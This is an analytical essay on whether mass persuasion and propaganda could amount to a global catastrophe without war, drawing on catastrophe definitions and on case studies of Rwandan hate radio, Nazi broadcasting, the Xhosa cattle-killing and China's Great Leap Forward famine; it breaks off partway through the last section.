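# Whether mass persuasion and propaganda can be a global catastrophe without war

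## What counts as a catastrophe, and what "in its own right" means

Mass persuasion is the organised attempt to change what large numbers of people believe, want or do. Governments, parties, churches, companies and charities all practise it, both honestly and dishonestly. The term covers vaccination drives as well as hate broadcasts, and much of what it covers is harmless or useful. Most of its worst known results are connected with war, because governments have used propaganda to start wars, keep populations fighting and prepare people to kill their neighbours.

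It is less clear whether war is an essential part of that story. Suppose a propaganda campaign succeeded completely, so that nearly everyone came to believe and want what its sponsor intended, and no war followed. Whether the result could still be a global catastrophe depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count as one, and on how much of the harm has to come from the persuasion.

### Persuasion, propaganda and manipulation

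The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) define persuasive communication in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, as a message whose sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. Their definition covers both informative and uninformative messages, but not bribes or outright coercion. A true warning about a contaminated well therefore counts as persuasion, but posting a guard at the well does not.

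Propaganda is mass persuasion run for a political, ideological or commercial sponsor, and it is selective or false where that serves the sponsor. The University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* lists several of the many other definitions scholars have proposed. Qualter's, from 1962, emphasises the deliberate attempt to form or control attitudes, while Ellul's, from 1965, emphasises an organised group that wants a mass of people to take part, actively or passively, in its actions. The difference matters for catastrophe because a regime can sometimes get all the participation it needs from people it has never convinced.

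A much-cited definition by Jowett and O'Donnell describes propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour towards the propagandist's ends. eCampusOntario's *What is Propaganda?* points out that this stays largely true if "propagandist" is replaced with "teacher". Reserving the word for bad causes does not help much. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) says that American historians could not then call Sam Adams's writings for the American Revolution propaganda.

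Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives everyday examples such as guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's), though philosophers disagree about which tactics count. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account is Noggle's, which treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make others violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. On this view, a preacher who frightens a congregation with a sermon on hellfire manipulates them if he is a cynic, but not if he sincerely thinks terror is the right response to hellfire.

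Large-scale manipulation is too simple a definition of propaganda. Quaranto and Stanley observe in *Propaganda* that although propaganda supposedly bypasses reason, it often works "in the mask of reason". Their example is Frederick Hoffmann's *Race Traits of the American Negro* (1896), a work of scientific racism full of statistics, whose readers could feel they were following the evidence. A campaign made up entirely of true statements can also mislead by what it leaves out. These distinctions hardly matter for counting the dead, because a sincere and well-argued campaign for a disastrous idea can kill as many people as a cynical one.

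### How bad an outcome has to be

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely describe a global catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They count an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They deliberately leave the range in between vague, though Baum (2009), reviewing the book, treats the upper figures as the definition. Ten million deaths is a usable threshold, and it is far higher than those in some laws on advanced AI.

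Bostrom and Cirkovic note that events have crossed this line many times in history. Their examples include the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and Stalinist totalitarianism as well as the two world wars, so political disasters can reach this scale without a war. The harm also doesn't have to consist of deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic grade severity by scope (how many people suffer) and intensity (how badly), and the upper end of intensity includes a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life, which is why their candidates include "worldwide tyrannies".

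A stricter threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. The forum author poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, puts the toll of the Second World War at about 75 million, or 3% of the world's population. That toll is more than seven times the ten-million threshold, but as a share of population it is less than a third of the stricter one. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of humanity.

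The highest threshold is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides it into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, which is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Persuasion bears most obviously on dystopia. In the EA Forum summary, Ord classifies dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them: none (undesired), some (enforced), or most or all (desired). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent human disempowerment as the third form, in which people might survive and even prosper but could never again steer their civilisation.

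A catastrophe need not look like a disaster while it is happening. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* stresses that humanity could lose its potential slowly or without anyone noticing. It quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the damage may be lifelong.

"Potential" is a slippery word, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries to replace it with something more exact. One natural thought is that humanity's potential is the best future still open to it. Greaves objects with the case of a global dictatorship that is almost certain to last until extinction but has a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still open, so on this definition nothing much has gone, which seems wrong. Greaves leans instead towards a definition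 by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the way the world turns out, and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports before the event. p_C is p adjusted for what would follow if C happened, and p_X is p adjusted for what would follow if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The fraction α is large; Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. In words, the event must destroy a large part of the value that immediate extinction would destroy.

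To apply this to the dictatorship with invented numbers, suppose the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover, and extinction is worth 0. After the takeover, the regime has a 99% chance of lasting, which would make the future worth 5, and a 1% chance of falling, which would return its value to 100. The expected value is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The loss of about 94 is more than 90% of the total, so the takeover counts as a catastrophe even though the regime might fall.

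The adjustment for C counts only what C would cause, not what C would merely be evidence of. Greaves justifies this with a case called Secret lock-in, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and uses powerful AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else still reasonably hopes for its overthrow. If they later learn the truth, that is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. A regime with complete control of propaganda would be well placed to keep such a secret, so public optimism would be poor evidence that a society could still recover.

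Something can also raise the chance of catastrophe without being one. Ord calls this an existential risk factor, borrowing the idea from public health, where researchers study individual diseases but also ask how much illness would be avoided if nobody smoked. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not kill everyone by itself, but the prospect of one makes cooperation harder and speeds up the building of weapons. Ord guesses that removing that prospect might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century, which Ord judges to be about one in six, so the reduction would be more than a percentage point. poppinfresh distinguishes three routes: tension that worsens other dangers, a war that does the damage directly, and a war that leaves the survivors too weak for the next disaster. Propaganda could in principle work in each of these ways, but it would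 be a catastrophe in its own right, rather than a risk factor, only if it did the damage directly.

### Three readings of "in its own right"

The phrase "in its own right" is ambiguous, and evidence for one meaning is often no evidence for another.

On the **no-war reading**, the claim is only that persuasion can lead to catastrophe without armed conflict along the way. A case passes if the harm would still meet the threshold with the persuasion but without the war. A famine in a country at peace passes if enough people die. The Rwandan genocide is a borderline case because it took place during a civil war. This reading is the easiest to satisfy, and it leaves open how much the persuasion contributed.

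The **main-cause reading** is stricter because it requires persuasion to be the principal cause, not one contributor among many. The test is to compare the death toll with what it would have been without the persuasion, with everything else unchanged. For example, an epidemic might kill 12 million people after a campaign against treatment, when 9 million would have died without the campaign. The epidemic passes the ten-million line, but the campaign does not, because it accounts for 3 million of the deaths.

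This test can give an unclear answer because many disasters have several necessary causes. If a famine requires both false harvest reports and soldiers who seize the grain, removing either one prevents it, so each seems to be responsible for every death. The test shows that the false reports were necessary, but ranking them above the soldiers takes a further argument, for instance that the seizures had gone on for years and did little harm until the reports became false. Also, even if the sponsor of the propaganda had kept quiet, a rival or an ordinary rumour might have spread the same belief.

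A causal link can be too flimsy to count. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and so leads, a century on, to permanent totalitarianism. The takeover would not have happened without the good deed, yet it seems strange to call the deed a catastrophe. One remedy is to count only causal chains that are predictable, or that would survive small changes in the circumstances. A long campaign that reliably produced willing supporters could meet this requirement, but a forgotten pamphlet that happened to inspire a future tyrant would not.

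On the **changed-minds reading**, the altered beliefs and desires are themselves the harm. The test is whether a world with the persuasion is much worse than one without it when the two match in deaths, health, wealth and safety. Bostrom and Cirkovic allow that it could be. They note that on many theories of value some conditions are worse than death, and they mention permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control. Ord's desired dystopias are gentler, and the examples that Convergence Analysis quotes include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion and worlds that never recognise some important form of injustice.

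Most such worlds also contain ordinary victims, though, and the test requires setting those aside. How bad the rest is depends on one's theory of a good life. Someone who thinks a life goes well if the person enjoys and endorses it will find little wrong with a contented, thoroughly manipulated population, while someone who values autonomy or true belief for its own sake will find a great deal wrong. On the second view, the border between argument and manipulation does matter, because people who had reached the same beliefs by reasons they could inspect would have lost much less.

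Propaganda should not be ruled out as a catastrophe "in its own right" just because its harm comes later. A rule that a catastrophe must contain its own harm, as a tsunami includes the drownings, would limit the phrase to this last reading. Greaves considers such a rule and finds that it excludes too much. Totalitarian takeover and extinction both do most of their damage through the long future that follows.

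### Measuring how far persuasion changes people

In their analysis of AI risk, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from an initial failure to a permanent disaster needs its own argument. The same standard should apply to propaganda. To cause a catastrophe, a message has to change people, the change has to alter what they do, their actions have to cause enormous harm, and the harm has to be impossible to reverse in time. Researchers have measured the early steps far better than the late ones.

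The percentage-point effect is the difference in average agreement or behaviour between people who received a message and people who did not. Suppose a campaign urges people to refuse a medicine. In the towns that it targets 33% refuse, and in similar towns that it leaves alone 30% do. The difference is 3 percentage points. But perhaps only half the people in the targeted towns ever saw the message, and some would have refused anyway. The persuasion rate, the share of people reached and not already convinced whose behaviour the message changed, corrects for both:

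f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T and C stand for the targeted group and the comparison (control) group. The terms yT and yC are the shares of each group that act as the message urges, and eT and eC are the shares that receive the message. The last term, y0, is the share that would act that way with no message.

The formula assumes that exposure is random and that each unconvinced person who gets the message has the same chance f of changing. The share acting in either group is then y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the targeted group's and rearranging gives f. Researchers often cannot observe y0, so they use yC instead. DellaVigna and Gentzkow consider this safe when hardly anyone in the control group saw the message or when the message's effect is small.

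For the medicine campaign, with an exposure gap of 50 points and y0 at 30%, the rate is 0.03/0.50 × 1/0.70, or about 8.6%. The campaign changed roughly one in twelve of the people it reached who were still open to change. If it reached everyone and the rate held, refusals would rise by 6 points.

The gap between the persuasion rate and the effect on a population can be much larger. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point, where only 10% of the targeted voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway. Only 2% of the group both received it and would not otherwise have voted, so the persuasion rate is 50%. Whether persuasion is a catastrophe depends on its effect on the population, not on this rate. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the chance that people act with the message, given that they would not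 have acted without it, and shows that the usual measure often overstates this rate.

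## How propaganda leads to war and mass killing

Rwanda in 1994 is the case where researchers have come closest to counting the killers that a propaganda campaign produced. Tutsis were about a tenth of the population, and the Hutu majority controlled the government. In October 1990 an army of Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. The government and the RPF signed a peace agreement in August 1993, but in April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane. Within days Hutu extremists took over the government and began a nationwide campaign to exterminate Tutsis. They and their followers killed between half a million and a million people before the RPF defeated them in July.

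The extremists had their own radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), founded by people with close ties to senior officials. It launched in July 1993 with popular music, gossip and phone-in shows, and soon became the most popular station in the country. Newspapers hardly circulated in the countryside, so most people relied on radio for news.

### From broadcast to massacre

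According to *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014), RTLM's presenters called Tutsis *inyenzi* (cockroaches), reported rebel atrocities, accused Tutsi civilians of conspiring with the rebels and described killing them as self-defence. An early draft of the study (Yanagizawa 2009) quotes a perpetrator who recalled the radio saying that "the enemy is the Tutsi" and who thought that people would not have joined the attacks otherwise.

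They also told listeners what would happen to those who killed and those who refused. After the extremists took power, RTLM made clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property. One killer later remembered piling up looted sheet metal while "the taxmen ignored us". The station's message of "kill or be killed" also threatened Hutus who stayed at home, and the threat was credible because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the new government. A listener with no hatred of Tutsis could conclude that joining in was safer. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition of persuasion excludes outright coercion, and this message is close to coercion.

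Radio helped people who were already organising the violence to coordinate. Presenters named individuals, said where to find them and read out the licence plates of people trying to escape. Local leaders who were still hesitating could also tell from the broadcasts that the hardliners were dominant in the capital.

Most followers then joined because someone came to get them. Officials and armed young men went from house to house and through bars and markets, collecting men for attacks and roadblocks. The attacking groups averaged 116 people in one survey, and many of their members had never heard the station.

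### Measuring the radio's effect

RTLM's founders probably put their transmitters where they expected sympathetic listeners, so comparing places that could receive the station with places that could not would prove little by itself. Yanagizawa-Drott got round this by using Rwanda's hills, which can block the signal to one village while a neighbouring village receives it clearly. He entered the positions and power of RTLM's two transmitters, on Mount Muhe and in the capital, Kigali, into radio engineering software to predict reception for every 90-metre square of the country. He then calculated the share of each village that the signal reached.

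To measure violence, he used the records of the gacaca courts, local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try genocide suspects. They prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 432,000 for violence as individuals. He could match the data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages, and for these he estimated

log(h) = β × r + controls + commune effect + error

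Here h is the number of people prosecuted in a village, and r is the share of the village with reception. The controls include the village's altitude and its distance to the transmitter. The commune effect accounts for whatever villages in the same commune (the next administrative level up) have in common, so the estimate depends on comparisons between nearby villages.

The estimate of β was about 0.5. Because h is in logarithms, this means a village with full reception had 62–69% more participants than a village with none. Few villages had close to full reception, however. A more typical gap of one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points of coverage, was associated with 12–13% more participation.

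Yanagizawa-Drott checked whether any radio station would have had the same effect. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no measurable difference. He also used a household survey from 1999–2000, which did not depend on the courts. Women in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, chiefly sons, which fits what historians know about whom the killers targeted.

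The effect also crossed village boundaries. When the share of people within 10 kilometres who could receive RTLM rose by one standard deviation (18 percentage points), militia participation in a village rose by about 48%. Reception further away made no difference, and individual violence did not spill over. The station probably won over some militia members, who then recruited or led others nearby. One killer remembered young militiamen arriving in vehicles from the surrounding areas to lead the bigger operations.

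Finally, Yanagizawa-Drott used these estimates to calculate that without RTLM, about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part, or 10% of the total. The station accounted for 6.5% of individual violence but 29% of militia violence (about 22,000 people). About 6,000 of those militia members joined because of reception in their own village, and about 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages.

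These figures count participants, because no reliable village-level record of deaths exists. If deaths were proportional to participants, RTLM caused about 50,000 of them, though Yanagizawa-Drott calls this extrapolation speculative. The true number could be higher, because militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing and the radio affected militias most. But even 29% of the conservative estimate of half a million deaths would be 145,000. The highest estimate of deaths in the whole genocide is a tenth of the ten-million threshold for a global catastrophe.

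### Reception is not listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that the study measured where people could receive RTLM, not who listened to it. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech group, draws on research into radio habits in Zambia and Kenya, where men carried portable radios to the fields and neighbours gathered around a shared set. Rwandan farmers often worked on slopes, where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. People in two villages with very different reception on the map might therefore have heard much the same broadcasts.

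This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it does not easily explain the result away. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, exposure differed less between villages than reception did, which would usually make a real effect look smaller. To create a false effect, listening habits would have to vary with the terrain in a way that was also correlated with violence. Danning suggests this could have happened because a government programme had moved many families to hillsides or valley bottoms, and the local terrain may have influenced which they chose.

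Danning also removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's model and tested both versions on villages he had not used to fit them. Given two villages at random, the full model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time, and the model without radio did so 64.5% of the time. He concludes that reception is a flawed measure of listening. But a cause that accounts for a tenth of participation can add almost nothing to predictions when villages differ in so many other ways, so the test is only weak evidence against an effect of radio. He also cites Nyseth Brehm, who found no link between radio coverage and killing at the level of whole communes. But averaging over a commune discards the differences between neighbouring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on.

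*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* draws on a 2002 survey by the political scientist Straus of 210 convicted and self-confessed perpetrators of the genocide, chosen at random in 15 prisons. When asked directly whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% of the 176 who answered said it had not. Nobody named radio as the most important reason, either for joining or for the genocide as a whole. They instead cited face-to-face recruitment, fear, obedience, revenge and loot.

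Straus found that the timing also fits poorly with the popular view. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory of the surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. Violence began as early as anywhere in some areas that probably had no radio reception. The international tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed only about ten attacks that followed the broadcast of a name or place. Straus calculates that even twenty times as many would be a small share of the total.

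His evidence also has gaps. Only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are known to come from the first, deadliest month, so worse broadcasts may have gone unrecorded. He and Yanagizawa-Drott also rely on conflicting information about which of RTLM's transmitters was stronger. In a later essay, Straus (2018) admits he is troubled that perpetrators' accounts of themselves somehow do not make sense, since people shape their stories in interviews and in court. This could bias the answers in either direction. A prisoner might blame the radio to excuse himself, or deny its influence because the authorities' orders make a better excuse.

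Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than their conclusions suggest. About 15% of Straus's respondents said that radio led them to take part, which is close to Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%, although the two figures measure different things. Those respondents were also more violent and more often leaders, though violent men may simply have been keener listeners. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of his argument, Straus says that RTLM emboldened hardliners and reinforced in-person recruitment, which is roughly the mechanism behind the spillovers. On either account, radio made the genocide larger but was not its main cause.

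### German radio before and after 1933

Germany provides a rarer kind of evidence because control of its radio network passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis. The network's programmes were largely apolitical until 1929, when the government introduced pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and within weeks the network was broadcasting Nazi propaganda.

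Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed when the content of broadcasts changed. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) compares districts with stronger and weaker signals. It estimates that the Nazis, who won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, they won 43.9%, and by the same estimate they would have won about 41% without radio. Radio therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of their gain since the November 1932 election.

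Hitler became chancellor before the Nazis controlled the radio, which matters for the argument about causes. He gained the office through a misjudged political deal, when his party had just fallen to 33.1% of the vote and radio broadcasts were still hostile to him. Being in government then gave the Nazis control of the radio and the police. By the March election, they were also arresting communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings.

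In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018), Selb and Munzert studied Hitler's speeches, the propaganda the Nazis could use before they had the radio. They recorded 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, attended by a total of at least 4.5 million people. For each election, they paired places he had visited with similar places he had not and compared how the vote changed. Most differences were within one percentage point of the eligible population. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, when Hitler gained votes where he appeared but lost the election. That campaign lasted only six days, Hitler flew to 21 events, and his opponent, President Hindenburg, did not campaign.

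Selb and Munzert tested only what a visit by Hitler added to everything else the party did. Their method would find no effect if a speech moved the whole country equally, or if local Nazi organisers were just as persuasive in places he didn't visit. Their results do largely rule out the idea that being near one of his speeches was enough to win over large numbers of voters.

Adena and colleagues looked for effects of radio on behaviour towards Jews under the dictatorship. Cities with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had about 21% more deportations of Jews to concentration camps and 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Many of the deportations followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. The effect varied widely between cities. It was about three times as large where townspeople had massacred Jews during the Black Death, in the 14th century. In cities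 that had a Jewish community at that time but no massacre, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

That reversal helps to separate persuasion from permission. If people had only learned from the broadcasts that they could attack Jews without punishment, hostility in tolerant cities might not have changed, but it should not have fallen. Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from changing people's minds, in one direction or the other. Radio had no clear average effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised those attacks and did not need volunteers.

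### Broadcasts that persuaded fighters to leave

Radio has also drawn people out of violence. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, fought one of Africa's longest insurgencies, and several radio stations broadcast messages urging its fighters to defect. In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) measured the results much as the Rwandan study did, using differences in coverage caused by the terrain. They also divided the region into a grid and compared each square with itself over time as coverage changed. More defection broadcasting led to more defections, fewer deaths, less violence against civilians and fewer clashes with security forces.

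According to the American Economic Association's account of the research, the broadcasts worked better when cotton prices were high and worse when peanut prices were high, for reasons that Armand and colleagues could not determine. The study makes the Rwandan result more believable because it shows, in another war, that radio can change a decision as serious as whether to fight. It also suggests that persuasion depends on whether the message gives people a practical reason to act. RTLM told listeners that killing was safe and profitable, and the defection broadcasts told fighters that they could go home.

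### War between states and nuclear escalation

Propaganda can make peace harder to reach during a war, even though a government with an army does not need it to raise a mob. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites formal modelling in which propaganda blocks peace by making the two populations disagree about the odds of winning. If both expect victory, each will reject terms the other could accept.

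Leaders in a nuclear crisis also have very little time. Suppose that two nuclear powers have their forces on alert, and a fabricated video spreads in which a general on one side orders an attack. Investigators may need days to find out who made it, while the leaders on the other side fear losing their weapons if they wait and their public demands a response. The accused government broadcasts a denial, but viewers who know how good fakes have become may not believe it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan's civil war, discusses how deepfakes (realistic recordings made with AI) can falsify orders, and how the suspicion that anything might be a deepfake leads people to reject genuine recordings.

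The evidence for this danger is thin. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* draws on work showing that fake media can manufacture provocations, hide who is responsible and shorten the time for decisions. But most of its evidence on disinformation comes from conflict within countries, and it presents the idea that the same effects would occur between great powers as a hypothesis. It also reports that 75% of UN peacekeepers say disinformation affects their safety, but they work in today's conflict zones, so the figure is very little evidence about a standoff between nuclear states. Nuclear powers have satellites, radar and direct lines to each other, so a video would rarely be their only source of information.

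In this scenario, a forged order that fools a president and a few generals is deception, but it is not mass persuasion. Propaganda matters if it makes the forgery believable, or if it makes the public so angry that restraint becomes politically impossible. A nuclear war could pass every threshold for a catastrophe, but because the deaths would come from the war, it would not count if the main question excludes war. The propaganda would then be a risk factor.

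### Whether genocide counts as conflict

Genocide is harder to classify. A war has at least two sides that fight, but Yanagizawa-Drott notes that Tutsi civilians in Rwanda had essentially no coordinated defence. He follows scholars who separate genocide from civil war because in genocide the killing is large and one-sided and the state intends to destroy a group. Other scholars draw the boundaries differently.

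If "without war" means only without fighting between armed sides, then a large enough genocide by a government at peace would count as a catastrophe without war, and propaganda could lead to one through violence. If the phrase excludes all organised violence, propaganda would have to cause the catastrophe through deadly false beliefs, permanent tyranny or a failure to deal with other dangers. The first meaning is closer to ordinary usage, since it would be strange to say a country was at war because its government was murdering people who did not fight back.

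Even so, the known cases give only limited support. The political scientist Barbara Harff, whose count Yanagizawa-Drott cites, estimates that nearly fifty genocides and politicides (mass killings of political groups) since 1945 killed up to 22 million noncombatants. That total is more than twice the ten-million threshold, but the average is less than half a million per episode. A single episode could pass the threshold only if the target group were much larger than the Rwandan Tutsi, which would probably require a much larger country.

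The worst cases also tend to involve war. Straus names an intense civil war as one of the three main causes of the Rwandan genocide, along with a state that could mobilise people locally and a long history of dividing them by ethnicity. The rebel advance weakened the moderates and made talk of self-defence sound plausible. Without it, the same broadcasts might have persuaded far fewer people. The Nazis began persecuting Jews in peacetime but did most of their killing during the Second World War.

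### Armed organisation and state backing

RTLM was on the air for nine months before the nationwide killing began. The killing started within days of the extremists' takeover of the government, when they could both promise and deliver impunity. According to Straus, the extremists prevailed over other Hutus chiefly because they controlled key military units and militias. Militia leaders, who already had members down to the village level, handed out weapons and set up roadblocks. Alan Kuperman, whom Straus cites, doubts that the broadcasts were essential, partly because the officers had their own means of communication.

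During the genocide, Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million, and the American government decided against it. Yanagizawa-Drott's figures imply that without RTLM about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part in the genocide, which makes the refusal look very hard to defend, though more than 450,000 would still have taken part. His calculation assumes that nobody would have replaced the station.

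German propaganda depended on the state in a similar way. The broadcasts led people to inform on others, but a denunciation could send someone to a concentration camp only because there were already camps, and police to act on it.

With that kind of apparatus, a government may not need to persuade many people. Danning quotes Straus's observation that elites can carry out a genocide without mass participation as long as citizens do not mobilise to resist. RTLM urged its listeners to kill their neighbours, but most of the killers Straus interviewed said it was not why they joined. Persuading people to stay at home while soldiers and militias do the killing is much easier, but none of these studies measured how well propaganda does this.

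## How mass false belief can kill without war

A false belief about food, disease or danger can kill large numbers of people without anyone attacking them. They act on the belief, lose something they need to stay alive as a result, and discover the mistake too late to repair it. A farmer who trusts a prophecy and does not sow will find out when the stored grain is gone and the planting season has passed, and a smoker who believes cigarettes are safe may not find out for thirty years.

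Experience corrects most false beliefs before they do this much damage. The exceptions tend to involve a long delay between the act and its result, a ready excuse for each failure, or a decision-maker who does not suffer the consequences. In the last case, the people who die are not the ones who hold the belief. If only a president was convinced, the deaths are not a result of mass persuasion, however many there are.

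### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 a teenage girl called Nongqawuse said that two strangers had spoken to her in the fields near the Gxarha river, in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, and had given the names of men who died long ago. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, quotes the only account of their message that he considers reliable. In it, the strangers said that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the Xhosa slaughtered all their cattle, which people practising witchcraft had reared with defiled hands. The Xhosa also had to stop cultivating, dig new corn pits and build new houses and cattle-folds.

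Cattle gave the Xhosa food, wealth, bride payments and a link to their ancestors (Daily Dispatch, *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing*, 2026), so the prophecy demanded nearly everything they had. Nongqawuse's uncle, Mhlakaza, took the message to the chiefs. Nongqawuse showed visitors black shapes in the river and said they were the "new people" waiting to rise. Some left convinced, while others called her a fraud. Most Xhosa never went and had to rely on rumour and other people's reports (Peires, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, 1986).

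The most important convert was the king, Sarhili, who ordered his people to kill their cattle, destroy their corn and leave their fields unplanted. Xhosa chiefs had no standing armies, and the king had little formal power over them, so his order depended on his moral authority.

Nongqawuse first set the resurrection for mid-August 1856. When nothing happened, she and Mhlakaza blamed the minority who had refused to kill their cattle, saying that the new cattle could not rise until all the old ones were dead. The movement used the same excuse to survive further disappointments in November, January and February, and collapsed only in May 1857. Peires points out that the unbelievers' resistance delayed the discovery that the prophecy was false, because nobody could say the Xhosa had fully followed its instructions while anyone still had cattle.

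About 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle, slaughtering some 400,000 animals. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home in search of food. None of these figures comes from a proper count. The number of cattle comes from a colonial official's letter of January 1857, and the number of dead from a newspaper and a bishop, though Peires reached a similar total. Akbulut (2025), in *Güney Afrika'da Xhosa Halkı ve İngiliz Misyonerleri ile Çatışması*, gives a range of 35,000 to 50,000 deaths. Peires based the number of migrants on the 29,142 Xhosa who registered for work in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857, which leaves out those who entered illegally or went elsewhere.

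The population of British Kaffraria, the part of Xhosa territory that Britain had annexed in 1847, fell from 105,000 to under 27,000. That drop includes people who left as well as those who died, and it excludes losses in the independent Xhosa country to the east, where Nongqawuse and Sarhili lived.

Historians disagree about why so many people believed her. Peires thinks lungsickness, a bacterial cattle disease, was a necessary cause. It reached the Cape in 1853 with a shipload of Friesian bulls. Infected animals could look healthy for months, so quarantine failed, and some owners lost their entire herds. Only one Xhosa chiefdom took no part in the cattle-killing. It was Chief Anta's, high in the mountains, where the disease never arrived. Chief Feni resisted the prophecy until April 1857, after most of the dates it had predicted had passed without result, and began to slaughter his cattle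 when they fell ill.

But the disease alone was not enough to cause the mass slaughter. The Mfengu, allies of the Cape Colony, reported losing at least 90% of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest. The historian Christian Andreas considers the colonial figures for cattle losses unreliable, and notes that the disease had been among the Xhosa for more than a year before the slaughter began.

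Klaas (2025), in *Rectifying the 'false' colonial narrative of Nongqawuse and the cattle culling*, goes much further, arguing that the Xhosa were culling their herds to stop the infection and that the story of the prophecy covered up Britain's use of the disease as a weapon. He links this strategy to Sir George Grey, but the infected bulls landed the year before Grey became governor in 1854. Culling also cannot explain why people destroyed their corn and refused to sow. The British government did blame the prophecy, as Hansard records, but so did the Xhosa historian William Gqoba, whose account Peires uses. The evidence better fits a reply to Klaas in Daily Maverick (2025), which treats the disease as a contributing cause but probably not the only one.

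Colonial pressure also made the prophecy more attractive. British troops had burned crops and captured cattle in the war of 1850–53, leaving many families without a calf or a bag of seed. Grey then placed magistrates over the chiefs to break their power. But Peires finds no simple link between losing land and killing cattle. Sarhili and two other leading believers had lost no land in that war, while Anta had lost his and refused to kill cattle.

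According to South African History Online, Grey suppressed a charitable relief committee during the famine and had officials give rations only to people who agreed to work for the colonists. He wrote that "we can draw very great permanent advantages from the circumstances". Some of the 40,000 therefore died because the government withheld food that might have saved them.

Some people also killed their cattle because they were afraid of their neighbours. Believers raided unbelievers' herds and trampled their crops. But this pressure came mostly from people who believed the prophecy themselves, and without the prophecy there would have been no reason to destroy the grain. Persuasion was probably the main cause of the famine, which happened in peacetime, although a recent war had helped create the conditions for it. The death toll was one 250th of the ten-million threshold.

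### False harvests in China

The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward is far above that threshold, and China was not fighting a major war at the time. In 1958 Mao Zedong began a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, moving millions of farm workers into industry and the rest into large communes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths.

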